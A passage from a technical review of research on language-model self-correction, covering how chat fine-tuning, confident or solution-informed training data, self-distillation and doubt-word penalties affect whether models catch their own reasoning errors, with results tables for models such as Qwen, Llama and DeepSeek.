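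In 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, models explicitly rejected a wrong claim in their own thoughts more often when it was repeated under an outside role, with increases of 23 to 93 percentage points. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7 per cent of wrong claims when they appeared only in its own thoughts, and 70.0 per cent when they also appeared in the memory block.

Repeating the claim draws attention to it, so the comparison needs a control. When the researchers repeated the claim inside the model's thoughts, the rejection rate rose by only 6.7 percentage points. When they put the copy in brackets or neutral tags that didn't attribute it to anyone, the rate rose to between 33 and 40 per cent. Setting the claim apart from the surrounding text therefore accounted for nearly half of the rise to 70 per cent, and the memory block's label accounted for the rest.

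Warning the model that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong reduced how often it rejected the false step from 16.7 per cent to zero. The model often recomputed the problem and reached the right answer without mentioning that step. Chen and colleagues conclude that models lack "addressability", meaning that models do not treat a claim in their own reasoning as a separate object they can reject.

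Chen and colleagues counted a correction only if the model named the wrong claim, so their rejection rates leave out errors the model fixed silently. When they scored final answers instead, the changes were within the noise for 30 tasks. In Tsui's internal test, a model succeeds by giving the right answer, whether or not it admits a mistake. Both papers report that role matters, but they measure different consequences of it. A silent fix is enough for someone who wants only the answer, but not for a person or program that relies on the intermediate steps.

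In a further test, the role in which a claim appeared did affect the answers. Chen and colleagues took maths problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and planted a wrong claim in each. The model adopted the claim in its final answer in 83.3 per cent of cases when the claim appeared in the model's own thoughts, but in no more than 3.3 per cent when it came from a user, a tool or the memory block. Adding one sentence that told the model to treat the memory as true raised the rate for the memory block to 70 per cent. The model's resistance to outside errors is evidently a learned response to the wording of the conversation and is easy to override.

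Chen and colleagues think instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and good responses) causes the asymmetry, because it gives models much practice responding to messages from others and hardly any responding to their own thoughts. They did not train a model to test this.

### Correction words in the training data

Tsui counted correction markers (words such as "Wait" and "However") in datasets that developers use for fine-tuning. In ordinary chat data, the median example contains none. In two large datasets written by reasoning models, the median number is 30 to 170.

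Reasoning traces are much longer than chat answers, which explains some of this difference but probably not all of it. Kim and colleagues counted about 14 doubt words per thousand tokens in a reasoning model's answers. At that rate, even a 300-token chat answer would contain about four. The comparison is rough because their word list differed from Tsui's.

Data of this kind could produce the blind spot through the ordinary training loss, which makes a model more likely to produce whatever is frequent in the demonstrations. In chat demonstrations, the assistant almost always continues or stops after its own statements, so the model learns to give self-correction a probability near zero. When a user makes a mistake, however, a good demonstrator will often point it out, so training makes that response more probable.

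To test whether corrections in the data matter, Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 reasoning traces of at most 1,024 tokens each from the public Mixture-of-Thoughts collection. The average blind spot fell by 76.0 per cent.

| Test set | External accuracy, before → after | Internal accuracy, before → after | Blind spot, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% → 67.8% | 13.6% → 61.9% | 82.9% → 8.8% |
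| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% → 55.6% | 1.9% → 36.3% | 97.1% → 34.7% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% → 29.5% | 2.0% → 23.2% | 88.9% → 21.2% |

On SCLI5 and GSM8K-SC, the fall in the blind spot overstates the improvement. The model also became worse at correcting the user's errors on these sets, which shrinks the ratio's denominator. If external accuracy had not changed, the blind spots would have ended at about 22 and 44 per cent, not 9 and 35. On PRM800K-SC, external accuracy rose, so the fall understates the improvement. The large gains in internal accuracy are more convincing because they do not depend on the ratio.

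More than 98 per cent of the traces were not about mathematics, partly because most maths traces exceeded the length limit. Yet the model improved on maths problems. It is very unlikely to have learned the mathematics it needed from five thousand short texts on other subjects, so it probably learned when to use the mathematics it already knew.

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces could also help for reasons unrelated to corrections, such as getting the model used to writing longer answers. Tsui ran a control with the correction content removed from the same data and concludes that this content accounts for a large share of the improvement, but the paper gives no figure for that share. The remaining solutions still went through multiple-choice options and eliminated the wrong ones, which is close to making an attempt and correcting it. A model trained on them would still get some practice at correcting,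 so the comparison could understate the role of corrections.

### Whether chat training removed anything

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the contents of the training data. The retraining experiment supports part of that claim, since adding traces with corrections made a chat model correct itself far more often. But the experiment started from a model that had already gone through chat training, so it does not show that chat training had made the model correct itself less. A model that had never learned to correct itself would also have rarely done so at the start, and would also have improved with the added traces.

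Models may never have had a strong habit of correcting themselves. Kim and colleagues found that pretrained models correct themselves without prompting in fewer than 1 per cent of their maths solutions. This figure covers natural errors, so it can't be compared directly with Tsui's results on planted errors, but at that rate chat training had little spontaneous self-correction to remove.

A model can also develop a blind spot without getting worse at correcting itself. Suppose that a pretrained model corrects 5 per cent of errors, whether they appear in a user's message or its own output, and that chat training raises the rate for users' errors to 65 per cent but leaves the rate for its own at 5 per cent. The blind spot grows from zero to 92 per cent. It could also have grown because self-correction collapsed, and the benchmark's main number alone doesn't show which happened.

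Two models fine-tuned from the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B come close to providing the right comparison. Meta, which developed Llama, made the chat model in the table, and DeepSeek made a reasoning model by fine-tuning on data that included about 600,000 reasoning trajectories. The reasoning model's blind spots were 49.0, 13.4 and 0.5 per cent on the three sets, against 82.9, 97.1 and 88.9 per cent for the chat model. The kind of fine-tuning clearly has a large effect on the blind spot. Scores for the pretrained model would be needed to tell whether fine-tuning made the chat model worse at correcting its own errors, the reasoning model better, or both.

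A pretrained model has not learned to distinguish a user's turn from its own, so an experimenter could present a faulty solution as plain text and measure how often the model corrects it before chat training, then repeat the test in the same format afterwards. To measure how much a lack of self-corrections in the chat data contributes to any decline, the experimenter could train two copies of the model on datasets that differ only in whether the assistant sometimes corrects itself.

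### Planted errors and real ones

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct can solve most of the GSM8K-SC problems, so a wrong solution planted in its turn usually contradicts what it would have written. Its real errors occur mostly on problems that are hard for it, where it may be unable to produce the right answer.

Tsui therefore collected real errors from three small chat models and showed them to the same models as if the user had made them. Each set contained 76 to 274 errors, and the models corrected 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them, depending on the model and the set. When Tsui left out olympiad-level problems from one of the sources, the correction rates for that source rose from 6–10 per cent to 10–13 per cent.

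These are the errors that a model has shown it knows how to fix. Tsui treats the figures as a lower bound, because a model that fails to correct an error in a single reply may still succeed with a better prompt or a second attempt. Even so, the figures are far below the 65.2 per cent that Llama achieved on planted errors in GSM8K-SC. If a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong and could correct a tenth of those errors if they came from a user, handling its own errors the same way would correct three more answers.

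## Reasoning models trained on correct solutions without the doubts

Reasoning models correct themselves often enough that a loss of self-checking can be measured. Kim and colleagues tested such models before and after imitation fine-tuning in two papers, one on how models use expressed doubt and one on self-distillation. In both, they trained the models only on correct solutions and varied how much doubt those solutions expressed. They measured accuracy rather than how often a model catches an error, so a lower score is only indirect evidence of weaker self-checking.

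### Counting doubt words

In the self-distillation paper, Kim and colleagues measure expressed doubt by counting ten words: "wait", "hmm", "perhaps", "maybe", "actually", "alternatively", "seems", "might", "likely" and "check". To test this list, they collected 9,600 solutions from eight models and had GPT-5 copy out every expression of doubt and the word or phrase that signalled it, which produced more than 99,000 expressions. The ten words covered between 75 and 93 per cent of the most frequent signals, depending on the model family. The list leaves out some common phrases, such as "I think" and "make sure".

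Doubt words also tend to appear where the model is unsure what to write next. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, entropy at the doubt words was about 3.5 times the average for all tokens.

A longer answer will contain more doubt words simply because it is longer, so *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) counts them per thousand tokens. A high count is not always a good sign. In a training run described in *Purified OPSD* (2026), a DeepSeek model's uses of "Wait" rose from 34,000 to 83,000 while its other doubt words became rarer and its performance fell, which suggests that it was merely repeating itself. *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026) found more doubt words per thousand tokens in wrong answers than in right ones, possibly because hard problems cause both doubt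 and errors.

### Solutions rewritten with full confidence

For the experiment in their other paper, Kim and colleagues started with LIMO-v2, a set of 800 maths problems with long solutions written by three reasoning models. The solutions often express doubt, and each contains "Wait" 77 times on average. The researchers showed models each solution and had them rewrite it.

In one version, a teacher model rewrote the solutions, with instructions to leave out all trial and error and "State everything with full confidence". In the other, the model to be trained rewrote the solutions itself, with instructions to justify each step clearly and avoid ambiguous arguments. Another model judged the results, and only sound solutions went into the training data. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's rewrites were poor, so it trained on Qwen2.5-7B's instead.

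The March 2026 version of the paper gives these scores on AIME24, the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics competition:

| Starting model | Before training | After the teacher's confident solutions | After self-written confident solutions | After the original, doubtful solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, pretrained | 13.3% | 6.7% | 3.3% | 26.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pretrained | 16.7% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% |
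| Qwen3-14B-Base, pretrained | 16.7% | 13.3% | 3.3% | 60.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B, reasoning | 80.0% | same as next column | 23.3% | 73.3% |

One problem is worth 3.3 points. After training on confident solutions, the three pretrained models each solved at most four fewer problems, and one of them solved one more in one version. Changes this small can be due to chance. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 different random seeds and found standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, with especially large variation on AIME24.

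The reasoning model's result is much harder to attribute to chance, because the model went from solving 24 problems to solving 7. After training on the original solutions, it still solved 22, so fine-tuning on these problems did not by itself cause the drop.

The size of the fall is less certain, because each score before training is the higher of the results from two ways of generating answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B scored 80.0 per cent with moderately random sampling but 50.0 per cent when it always chose the most probable next token. Kim and colleagues used only the second method for the models trained on the original solutions. If they also used it for the models trained on confident solutions, the fall with that method is from 50.0 to 23.3 per cent, or eight problems.

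A revised version of the experiment covers five models, each trained on its own correct solutions, which it wrote under an instruction not to express doubt. The reported drops in score are smaller, for example from 80.0 to 43.3 per cent and from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent. Against a baseline of 50.0 per cent, a score of 43.3 would be a loss of only two problems. The experiment suggests that training on confident solutions is harmful but doesn't reliably estimate how much.

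### The same model with and without the solution

The self-distillation paper provides stronger evidence. Kim and colleagues used one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B, both to write the training solutions and to learn from them. When this model saw the full solution to a problem, its doubt words fell from 182.5 to 8.8 per answer. The researchers also gave it other kinds of help on the same 100 problems, each of which it solved in one to four of eight attempts. The last column below divides the doubt-word count by the average answer length.

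| What the model receives besides the problem | Correct answers | Average length in tokens | Doubt words per answer | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| The final write-up of a correct solution, without the reasoning before it | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| An answer written earlier with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
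| The full solution, including the reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |
| The full solution, with a request to include uncertainty | not reported | 3,098 | 31.4 | 10.1 |

With access to a correct write-up, the model answered correctly more than twice as often but deliberated for almost as long as before. Most of the doubt disappeared only when it also had a complete line of reasoning to follow.

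Asking the informed model to include uncertainty raised the count only to 31.4, but the rate per thousand tokens recovered to almost three quarters of its unguided level. Short answers account for most of the remaining gap in the count.

In one example, the task is to count the ways to place eight rooks on a 9 × 9 board so that none attacks another and all stand on the same colour. Without help, the model tries and drops several methods before finding one that gives 40,320. The output then includes a remark that this is 8! and a question about why, but the model keeps the answer anyway. When given the solution, it counts the arrangements for each colour and adds them to get the same number directly, so both responses pass outcome filtering.

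For the fine-tuning experiment, Kim and colleagues trained one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written without help and another on 800 correct answers written with the full solution in view. They then tested both on four sets of maths problems:

| Model | AIME24 | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 54.79% | 37.92% | 89.06% | 92.19% |
| After 800 unguided answers | 51.04% | 40.00% | 87.66% | 90.93% |
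| After 800 solution-guided answers | 20.21% | 12.71% | 57.03% | 65.52% |

Training on the guided answers lowered the model's scores by between 25 and 35 points on every set. Training on the unguided answers changed its scores by less than 4 points, with an increase on one set. These results are also less likely to be due to chance than those in the previous table, because the same pattern appears on all four sets and a score of 54.79 per cent on 30 problems must be an average over repeated attempts.

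The copy trained on unguided answers rules out general forgetting as the cause of the damage. If any further training on 800 of the model's own maths answers were harmful, this copy should have been damaged too, but it wasn't. It also trained on about six times as much text, because its answers averaged about 12,000 tokens and the guided ones about 2,000. Something about the guided answers must have caused the harm, even though all of them were correct.

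This is also close to a comparison between successful and error-free trajectories. The unguided answers reach the right result after false starts and reconsiderations, while the guided ones mostly reach it directly. The comparison is only approximate because Kim and colleagues did not count the mistakes in either set.

The control does not rule out disruption specific to the guided answers. A model without the solution would be unlikely to write them, so training on them may have moved the guided copy further from the starting model. Some of the harm may come from the size of that change rather than from the missing doubts.

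### Is length the real cause?

The answers in the two training sets also differ greatly in length. A model trained on 2,000-token answers may learn to stop before it has solved a hard problem, whether or not those answers express doubt.

Training on short answers does not always harm a model. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B mainly on the shortest of its own correct attempts, written without access to the solution. On 8,983 new problems, with a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, the fine-tuned model wrote a third fewer tokens and scored 82.0 per cent, against the original's 82.2 per cent. Lorup also interrupted the models every 2,048 tokens and forced them to answer, to find the point after which the answer no longer changed. About 86 per cent of the reduction in thinking came after that point.

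Much of a reasoning model's text is therefore unnecessary, and training the model on its own shortest answers removes mostly that part. *DoubtLess* (2026) shortened the reasoning of three models by 25 to 40 per cent during generation, without training and with no loss of accuracy on competition problems.

These reductions are much smaller than the sixfold difference between Kim and colleagues' two training sets. Lorup also found that the concise model did slightly worse on hard problems. When both models could generate up to 80,000 tokens, the concise one solved 25 fewer of 1,276 problems, and 15 of those 25 were in competition mathematics.

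Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions to 935 maths problems under two conditions. In one, they gave the model only the problem. In the other, they also gave it the final answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. They kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on the solutions from each condition.

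On MATH-500, the copy trained on the uninformed solutions scored 95.1 per cent, almost the same as the starting model's 95.2, while the copy trained on the informed ones scored 78.9. On two years of AIME problems, the two copies scored 71.7 and 44.4 per cent respectively.

The informed solutions were also shorter, so the researchers trained a third copy on uninformed solutions, each cut to the length of its informed counterpart. This copy scored 95.0 per cent on MATH-500, so length does not explain the loss in this experiment. The copy trained on informed solutions produced reasoning about 29 per cent longer than the copy trained on full-length uninformed solutions, so it had not learned to stop early. It also failed to finish 7.4 per cent of the problems, compared with 0.4 per cent.

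Lee and colleagues then left the answer visible but changed the instruction. When the model had to derive the result before stating it, training on its solutions gave 90.7 per cent. Two more neutral instructions gave 93.7 and 94.3. Most of the harm therefore came from asking the model to argue towards a known answer, while just seeing the answer lowered the score by about a point.

This makes length a less likely explanation for Kim and colleagues' result as well, although their model saw a full solution and not just an answer. It also suggests a possible explanation other than the missing doubts. An informed writer can state the answer early and then justify it, but a student model that copies this habit doesn't yet know the answer. In Lee and colleagues' data, 47.4 per cent of the informed solutions mentioned the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6 per cent of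 the uninformed ones.

Lee and colleagues did not report how much doubt their solutions expressed, so the missing doubts and the backward reasoning may both have contributed. In Kim and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, penalizing doubt words lowered the scores, which supports a separate role for doubt.

### How a written doubt could help

Kim and colleagues also offer a theory of why expressed doubt helps. A model that reasons without tools receives no new evidence after reading the problem. If it makes an early mistake that leads to no contradiction, every later step can follow correctly from the one before without bringing the model any closer to the right answer. They call this "silent divergence", or "procedural divergence" in the March version.

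Kim and colleagues measure progress by H, the uncertainty that remains about the right answer given the text so far. One bit of uncertainty means two equally likely answers, and each further bit doubles the number. They assume that after a silent divergence, the remaining routine steps together provide less information than the model still needs. It follows that routine steps alone can never bring H to zero, but this is little more than the assumption restated.

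Expressing doubt can help a model recover from a mistake. The model may have some internal sign that its reasoning is unreliable, and writing "Is that step correct?" makes that sign available when it generates later text. An unwritten doubt may also have a significant influence, because a language model uses the hidden states of earlier tokens when it computes later ones.

Let τ be the number of steps until the uncertainty falls to a target level η. Suppose that at every step before then, there is a probability of at least ρ that an expressed doubt lowers the uncertainty by at least δ. Kim and colleagues derive the bound

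E[τ] ≤ (E[H₀] − η) / (ρδ)

where H₀ is the uncertainty at the start and E stands for the average. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model with no idea of the answer starts with about 10 bits. Let the target be 1 bit, and suppose that one step in 20 brings a doubt that removes half a bit. The bound is then (10 − 1) / (0.05 × 0.5), or 360 steps. If fine-tuning makes useful doubts ten times rarer, it rises to 3,600 steps, which may be more than the model has room for.

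The result depends on the assumption that useful doubts keep occurring at a minimum rate, however far the reasoning has gone wrong. The mathematics does not prove that doubts are informative. A model that often writes "wait" but then repeats its mistake still has a ρ close to zero.

The proof also requires that the other steps not raise the uncertainty on average. Misplaced doubts could raise it, and about three in four of the unprompted doubts that Kim and colleagues examined questioned correct work.

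Subtracting η is a small flaw in the formula. If the model starts just above the target, the bound can be less than one step, even though a useful doubt takes 20 steps on average to appear. Omitting the subtraction corrects this and gives a bound of 400 steps in the example.

### Training on solutions full of doubt

If removing doubts harms a model, adding them might help. Kim and colleagues also trained the same models on the 800 original LIMO solutions (last column of the first table). Qwen2.5-7B's score doubled, and Qwen3-14B-Base's rose from 16.7 to 60.0 per cent. The trained Qwen3 model averaged 62.3 per cent over 16 attempts, so its gain was not due to one lucky run. Two versions of reinforcement learning had brought the same pretrained model to 45.2 and 50.4 per cent.

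Other models got worse. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from five solved problems to none, although it had started slightly ahead of Qwen2.5-7B. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct also ended near zero, but it had solved only one problem before training. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B appeared to fall from 80.0 to 73.3 per cent, but this decline may not be real, since the starting model scored only 50.0 per cent when tested the same way as the trained one.

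Kim and colleagues argue that 800 examples are too few to teach much new mathematics. They think the examples teach a model to express doubt and act on it, which works only if the model is already fairly close to doing so. They measured the probability that each starting model gave to "Wait" and "Alternatively" where these words occur in the LIMO solutions. The models that improved after training had given the words a low probability, though still within the normal range of what they might write, while the models that failed had given them a far lower one.

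This result fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that a pretrained model's existing habits affect what it gains from later training, but it is a correlation across a handful of models, and those that failed differ in other ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B-Instruct were designed for texts of about 4,000 tokens, while the Qwen3 models trained on LIMO wrote 16,000 to 19,000 tokens per AIME problem. A model that cannot handle such long texts could fail for that reason alone.

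The style of the demonstrations may matter too, because a weaker model can learn to abandon an approach without learning when it should. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) fine-tuned a pretrained Qwen3-8B on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and found that the model copied R1's frequent branching into new approaches, which may have kept it from reaching correct answers.

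If Kim and colleagues' explanation is right, training on confident solutions could make doubt words so improbable that a model, like Qwen2.5-Math-7B, would be unable to benefit later from a small set of examples that express doubt. Training the damaged DeepSeek models on the original LIMO solutions would show whether their scores recover.

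## Training on the model's own attempts: when checking survives

Kim and colleagues damaged a reasoning model by fine-tuning it on a fixed set of confident solutions. Reinforcement learning instead trains a model on its own recent attempts, so each update uses text the model already tends to write. Several groups have found that this on-policy training does less harm to a model's other abilities. One explanation is that it changes the model less. If so, self-checking might survive it too.

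### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions or tool use. They trained dozens of copies with different settings, some by imitation and others by GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning. GRPO samples a group of attempts at one problem, checks the results automatically, and makes attempts that score above the group's average more probable and the rest less probable. The researchers then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks. Among models that performed equally well on the new task, those trained by GRPO had lost much less performance on the benchmarks.

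The best predictor of forgetting was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the starting model π₀ and the fine-tuned model π, measured on prompts x from the new task:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y | x) log [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

The sum runs over possible answers y. It is zero if each answer has the same probability under both models, and it grows as the fine-tuned model makes the starting model's usual answers less probable. A quadratic function of this quantity explained 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models, and 96 per cent in a simpler experiment with a small image classifier.

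In that simpler experiment, the classifier could answer with any even digit for an image of an even digit, and any odd digit for an odd one, so many different labellings were perfect. Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the perfect labelling closest to what the classifier already did and trained a copy to imitate it. This copy forgot even less than one trained by reinforcement learning, so the harm comes from demonstrations that are far from the model's own behaviour, not from imitation itself.

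The paper also proves that keeping only a model's correct attempts gives the closest possible distribution in which every answer is right. Here is what that could mean for checking, with invented figures:

| | Right, with a check | Right, without a check | Wrong | Divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0 |
| Fully trained on its own correct attempts | 60% | 40% | 0% | 0.69 |
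| Fully trained on error-free demonstrations | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.61 |

Both trained models are always right, but only the one that stayed closer to the starting model still checks its work. The last column uses KL(π ‖ π₀), as the proof does, because KL(π₀ ‖ π) becomes infinite when an answer's probability reaches zero. In the image experiment, KL(π ‖ π₀) predicted forgetting almost as well as KL(π₀ ‖ π) did.

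### Fresh data, penalties and replay

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found the same advantage in models with up to 8 billion parameters. After learning to imitate a larger model's correct solutions to the Countdown game, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained 25.5 points on the game but lost an average of 36.4 points on other tasks. After training with GRPO, it gained 60.4 points on the game and lost nothing on the other tasks.

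To avoid forgetting, a model had to train on its own text and write that text during training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks when it trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, written before training began. It lost 28.9 points with a larger model's answers and 0.3 with GRPO. Two other models, which wrote new answers at the start of each pass through the questions, forgot little or nothing. Kim and colleagues' reasoning model kept its maths scores after training on a fixed set of its own unguided answers, but they tested it only on maths.

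The same figures are evidence against a strict link between drift and forgetting. The copy trained on its own old answers had a smaller divergence than the copy trained on the larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more. Across all their runs, Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between divergence and forgetting.

If drift does matter, a developer can penalise it. Reinforcement learning often maximises the reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀), where β sets the strength of the penalty. When Chen and colleagues removed this penalty, forgetting barely changed, except in Llama models trained to follow instructions. Sampling from the current model therefore seems to limit forgetting by itself. Older remedies restrict how far the parameters move, but in the image experiment the size of the parameter change explained only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting, depending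 on how the researchers measured the change.

Another remedy is to return to earlier material, as ALVINN did with its buffer of old road scenes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) tested a version proposed by Thinking Machines. After imitation fine-tuning, the model practises on general prompts, with the model from before fine-tuning as its teacher. This restored some but not all of the lost abilities.

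Their own method did better. For each task, they put an expert's demonstration into the input of a copy of the model, then trained the model to match the copy's predictions on the model's own attempts. On a tool-use task, the copy diverged from the starting model by 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned directly on the demonstrations.

None of these three papers measured whether a model still catches its own errors. The closest result comes from Shenfeld and colleagues, who trained the reasoning model Olmo-3-7B-Think on medical answers that included no reasoning. Imitating these answers lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 per cent and its average answer length from 4,612 to 3,273 tokens. When the teacher was instead a copy of the model that could read the demonstrations, accuracy rose to 43.7 per cent and answers averaged 4,180 tokens. Length is a weak measure of checking, since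 much of a reasoning model's text is unnecessary.

A small divergence would not guarantee that checking survives either. At a position where the starting model writes "wait" 5 per cent of the time, reducing that to 0.5 per cent adds only about 0.07 to KL(π₀ ‖ π). A penalty on drift is the same for this tenfold cut in checking as for a harmless change of wording that adds 0.07.

Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that their trained models sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when the input contained no such text. The models had learned these phrases from their teacher, a copy of the model that did have a text in its input. A student could pick up its teacher's confidence in the same way.

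### A teacher that has seen the solution

Kim and colleagues tested this with SDPO, a method introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). GRPO gives an attempt a single score, which does not show where it went wrong. SDPO is meant to give feedback on every token:

1. The model being trained, called the student, receives only the problem and writes several attempts.
2. A program puts a correct solution, usually one of the student's own earlier successes, into the input of a copy of the model. This copy is the teacher.
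3. The teacher writes nothing. It reads the student's attempt and, at each position, computes probabilities for the next token from the problem, the solution and the student's text up to that point.
4. An update moves the student's probabilities at each position towards the teacher's.

The loss for an attempt y at problem x, with the solution c in the teacher's input, is

L(θ) = Σ_t KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | x, c, y_<t) )

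The update changes only the student's side of this comparison. *DemoPSD* (2026) explains that if the update also changed the teacher's side, the teacher could become more like the student and ignore the solution.

The contexts in SDPO are on-policy, but the targets are not, because they depend on a solution the student will not have after training. Suppose the student writes "Wait" where it gave the word a probability of 30 per cent, and the teacher, with the solution in its input, gives it 5 per cent. The update makes the student less likely to write "Wait", even if writing it led to the right answer. In that case, GRPO would have made the word more probable because it was part of a successful attempt.

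Kim and colleagues measured this disagreement. The divergence between student and teacher averaged 0.076 over common tokens. It was about twice that for the most common form of "Wait" and nearly seven times that for one form of "Hmm".

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) gives more extreme examples. In one attempt that reached the right answer, a teacher with the solution gave the word "but" about 300,000 times less probability than the student did. In another that ended in a wrong answer, it gave "wait" about 140 times less, although the student needed to reconsider. These examples were selected, but a teacher without the solution tended to support such words.

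### SDPO against GRPO

Kim and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B on about 14,000 maths problems, once with GRPO and once with SDPO. Its AIME24 score rose slightly under GRPO, from 54.7 to 56.0 per cent, but fell by about 40 per cent of its starting value under SDPO when the teacher was given the full solution. On the easier AMC23 problems, the score rose from 89.3 to 91.1 per cent under GRPO and fell by about 15 per cent under SDPO. The losses were smaller when the teacher was given only the final write-up of the solution, without the reasoning before it, but the model still did worse than before training.

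Expressions of uncertainty changed in the same direction as the scores. Answers contained an average of 21.4 before training, 24.4 after GRPO and 9.2 after SDPO, according to counts made with GPT-5.4. SDPO also concentrated the DeepSeek model's predictions more on single tokens, so it had changed more than the model's choice of words.

One of the paper's examples is an AIME problem that asks for the number of ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. Read as numbers, the two rows must add up to 999 and the three columns to 99. The model trained with SDPO worked out that the digits in each column must sum to 9, multiplied the ten choices for each column and answered 1,000. It never applied the column condition, which reduces the count to 45. The model trained with GRPO found both restrictions and tested its result on several grids.

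SDPO used a learning rate ten times higher than GRPO's, which could have caused some of the damage, so Kim and colleagues also ran it at the lower rate. The decline was slower but reached the same level. Asking the teacher to express as much uncertainty as possible helped only slightly.

Among other models, Qwen3-1.7B lost 45.9 per cent of its AIME24 score under SDPO, and Qwen3-8B in its long reasoning mode lost 12.1 per cent. GRPO also reduced Qwen3-8B's expressions of doubt, with little change in its scores. Evidently that model could lose some expressions of doubt without scoring much lower, but SDPO removed too many.

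Kaur and colleagues separated the effect of the shown solution from that of on-policy distillation. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on their own attempts with three different teachers, and averaged the scores on three maths competitions:

| Teacher | Average score | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% | 3.85 |
| Qwen3-8B, without the solution | 39.2% | 3.79 |
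| Qwen3-8B, with the solution | 35.0% | 2.54 |
| A copy of the student, with the solution | 30.8% | not reported |

The same larger teacher helped the student when the teacher was given only the problem, but harmed the student when it was also given the solution. This is the clearest evidence that the extra information causes the harm. Kaur and colleagues trained five reasoning models, each with a copy of itself that had this extra information, and all five got worse, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

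The damage appeared only when the token limit was high. With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they finished sooner. With a limit above 32,000 tokens, they did as well as before or worse. An evaluation with a short limit could therefore show an improvement in a model that has lost some of its ability to solve hard problems.

The fall in doubt may not explain the whole loss. Across the five models, verification words per thousand tokens fell by 17 per cent, but backtracking words fell by only 2.5 per cent and hedges by 4.5 per cent. Kaur and colleagues say they have not established the cause.

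### Penalising the words themselves

Kim and colleagues' penalty on doubt words, mentioned earlier, tests whether losing doubt does harm without a teacher. They added it to GRPO, which normally gives every token in an attempt the same advantage A, a number that is positive if the attempt did better than its group and negative if it did worse. At each of the ten doubt words, they replaced A with

Ã = min(A, −0.5)

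Suppose three of eight attempts are correct. In the usual form of GRPO, each token in a correct attempt then has an advantage of about 1.29, and each token in a wrong attempt has an advantage of about −0.77. The penalty lowers the advantage of a "wait" in a correct attempt from 1.29 to −0.5 and leaves a "wait" in a wrong attempt at −0.77. Training then makes doubt words less probable in both correct and wrong attempts, but rewards right answers as before.

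Scores fell, but less than under SDPO. This experiment had no informed teacher, so suppressing the words must have caused the drop. The drop may have been smaller because the model expressed doubt in words outside the list, as Kim and colleagues suggest, or because SDPO also does harm in other ways.

The experiment does not fully isolate the effect of penalizing doubt. Words such as "check", "might" and "likely" have other uses, and penalizing any ten common words in correct solutions may disturb a model's reasoning. A run that penalized ten equally common words unrelated to doubt would show how much of the loss comes from that disturbance.

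### When the teacher changes too

In the main SDPO runs, the teacher stayed fixed at the starting model. In the original method, each update moves the teacher 5 per cent of the way towards the student's current parameters. Kim and colleagues found that this moving teacher made the damage worse. As training makes the student more confident, the updates make the teacher more confident too, and the teacher's predictions then increase the student's confidence further.

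Yin and colleagues found the opposite. They trained Qwen3-8B with its long reasoning mode switched off, and replaced the teacher with the current student after every update. On wrong answers, the teacher's probability of stopping fell from 90.4 to 41.3 per cent, and where a reflective word such as "Wait" occurred, its probability of writing one rose from 32.8 to 77.4 per cent. The model averaged 65.8 per cent on four competitions, against 48.0 per cent with a fixed teacher.

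The two results may be compatible because a feedback loop amplifies whichever change comes first. Kim and colleagues' model expressed a lot of doubt before training and less afterwards, while Yin and colleagues' model expressed little before and more afterwards. The training also differed in ways that affect the direction of the first change. Yin and colleagues placed the solution in the model's own turn and used a form of the loss that gives more weight to tokens to which the teacher assigns high probability and the student low probability. When they switched to the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which Kim and colleagues used, the score fell to 18.0 per cent, slightly below the untrained model's 19.5.

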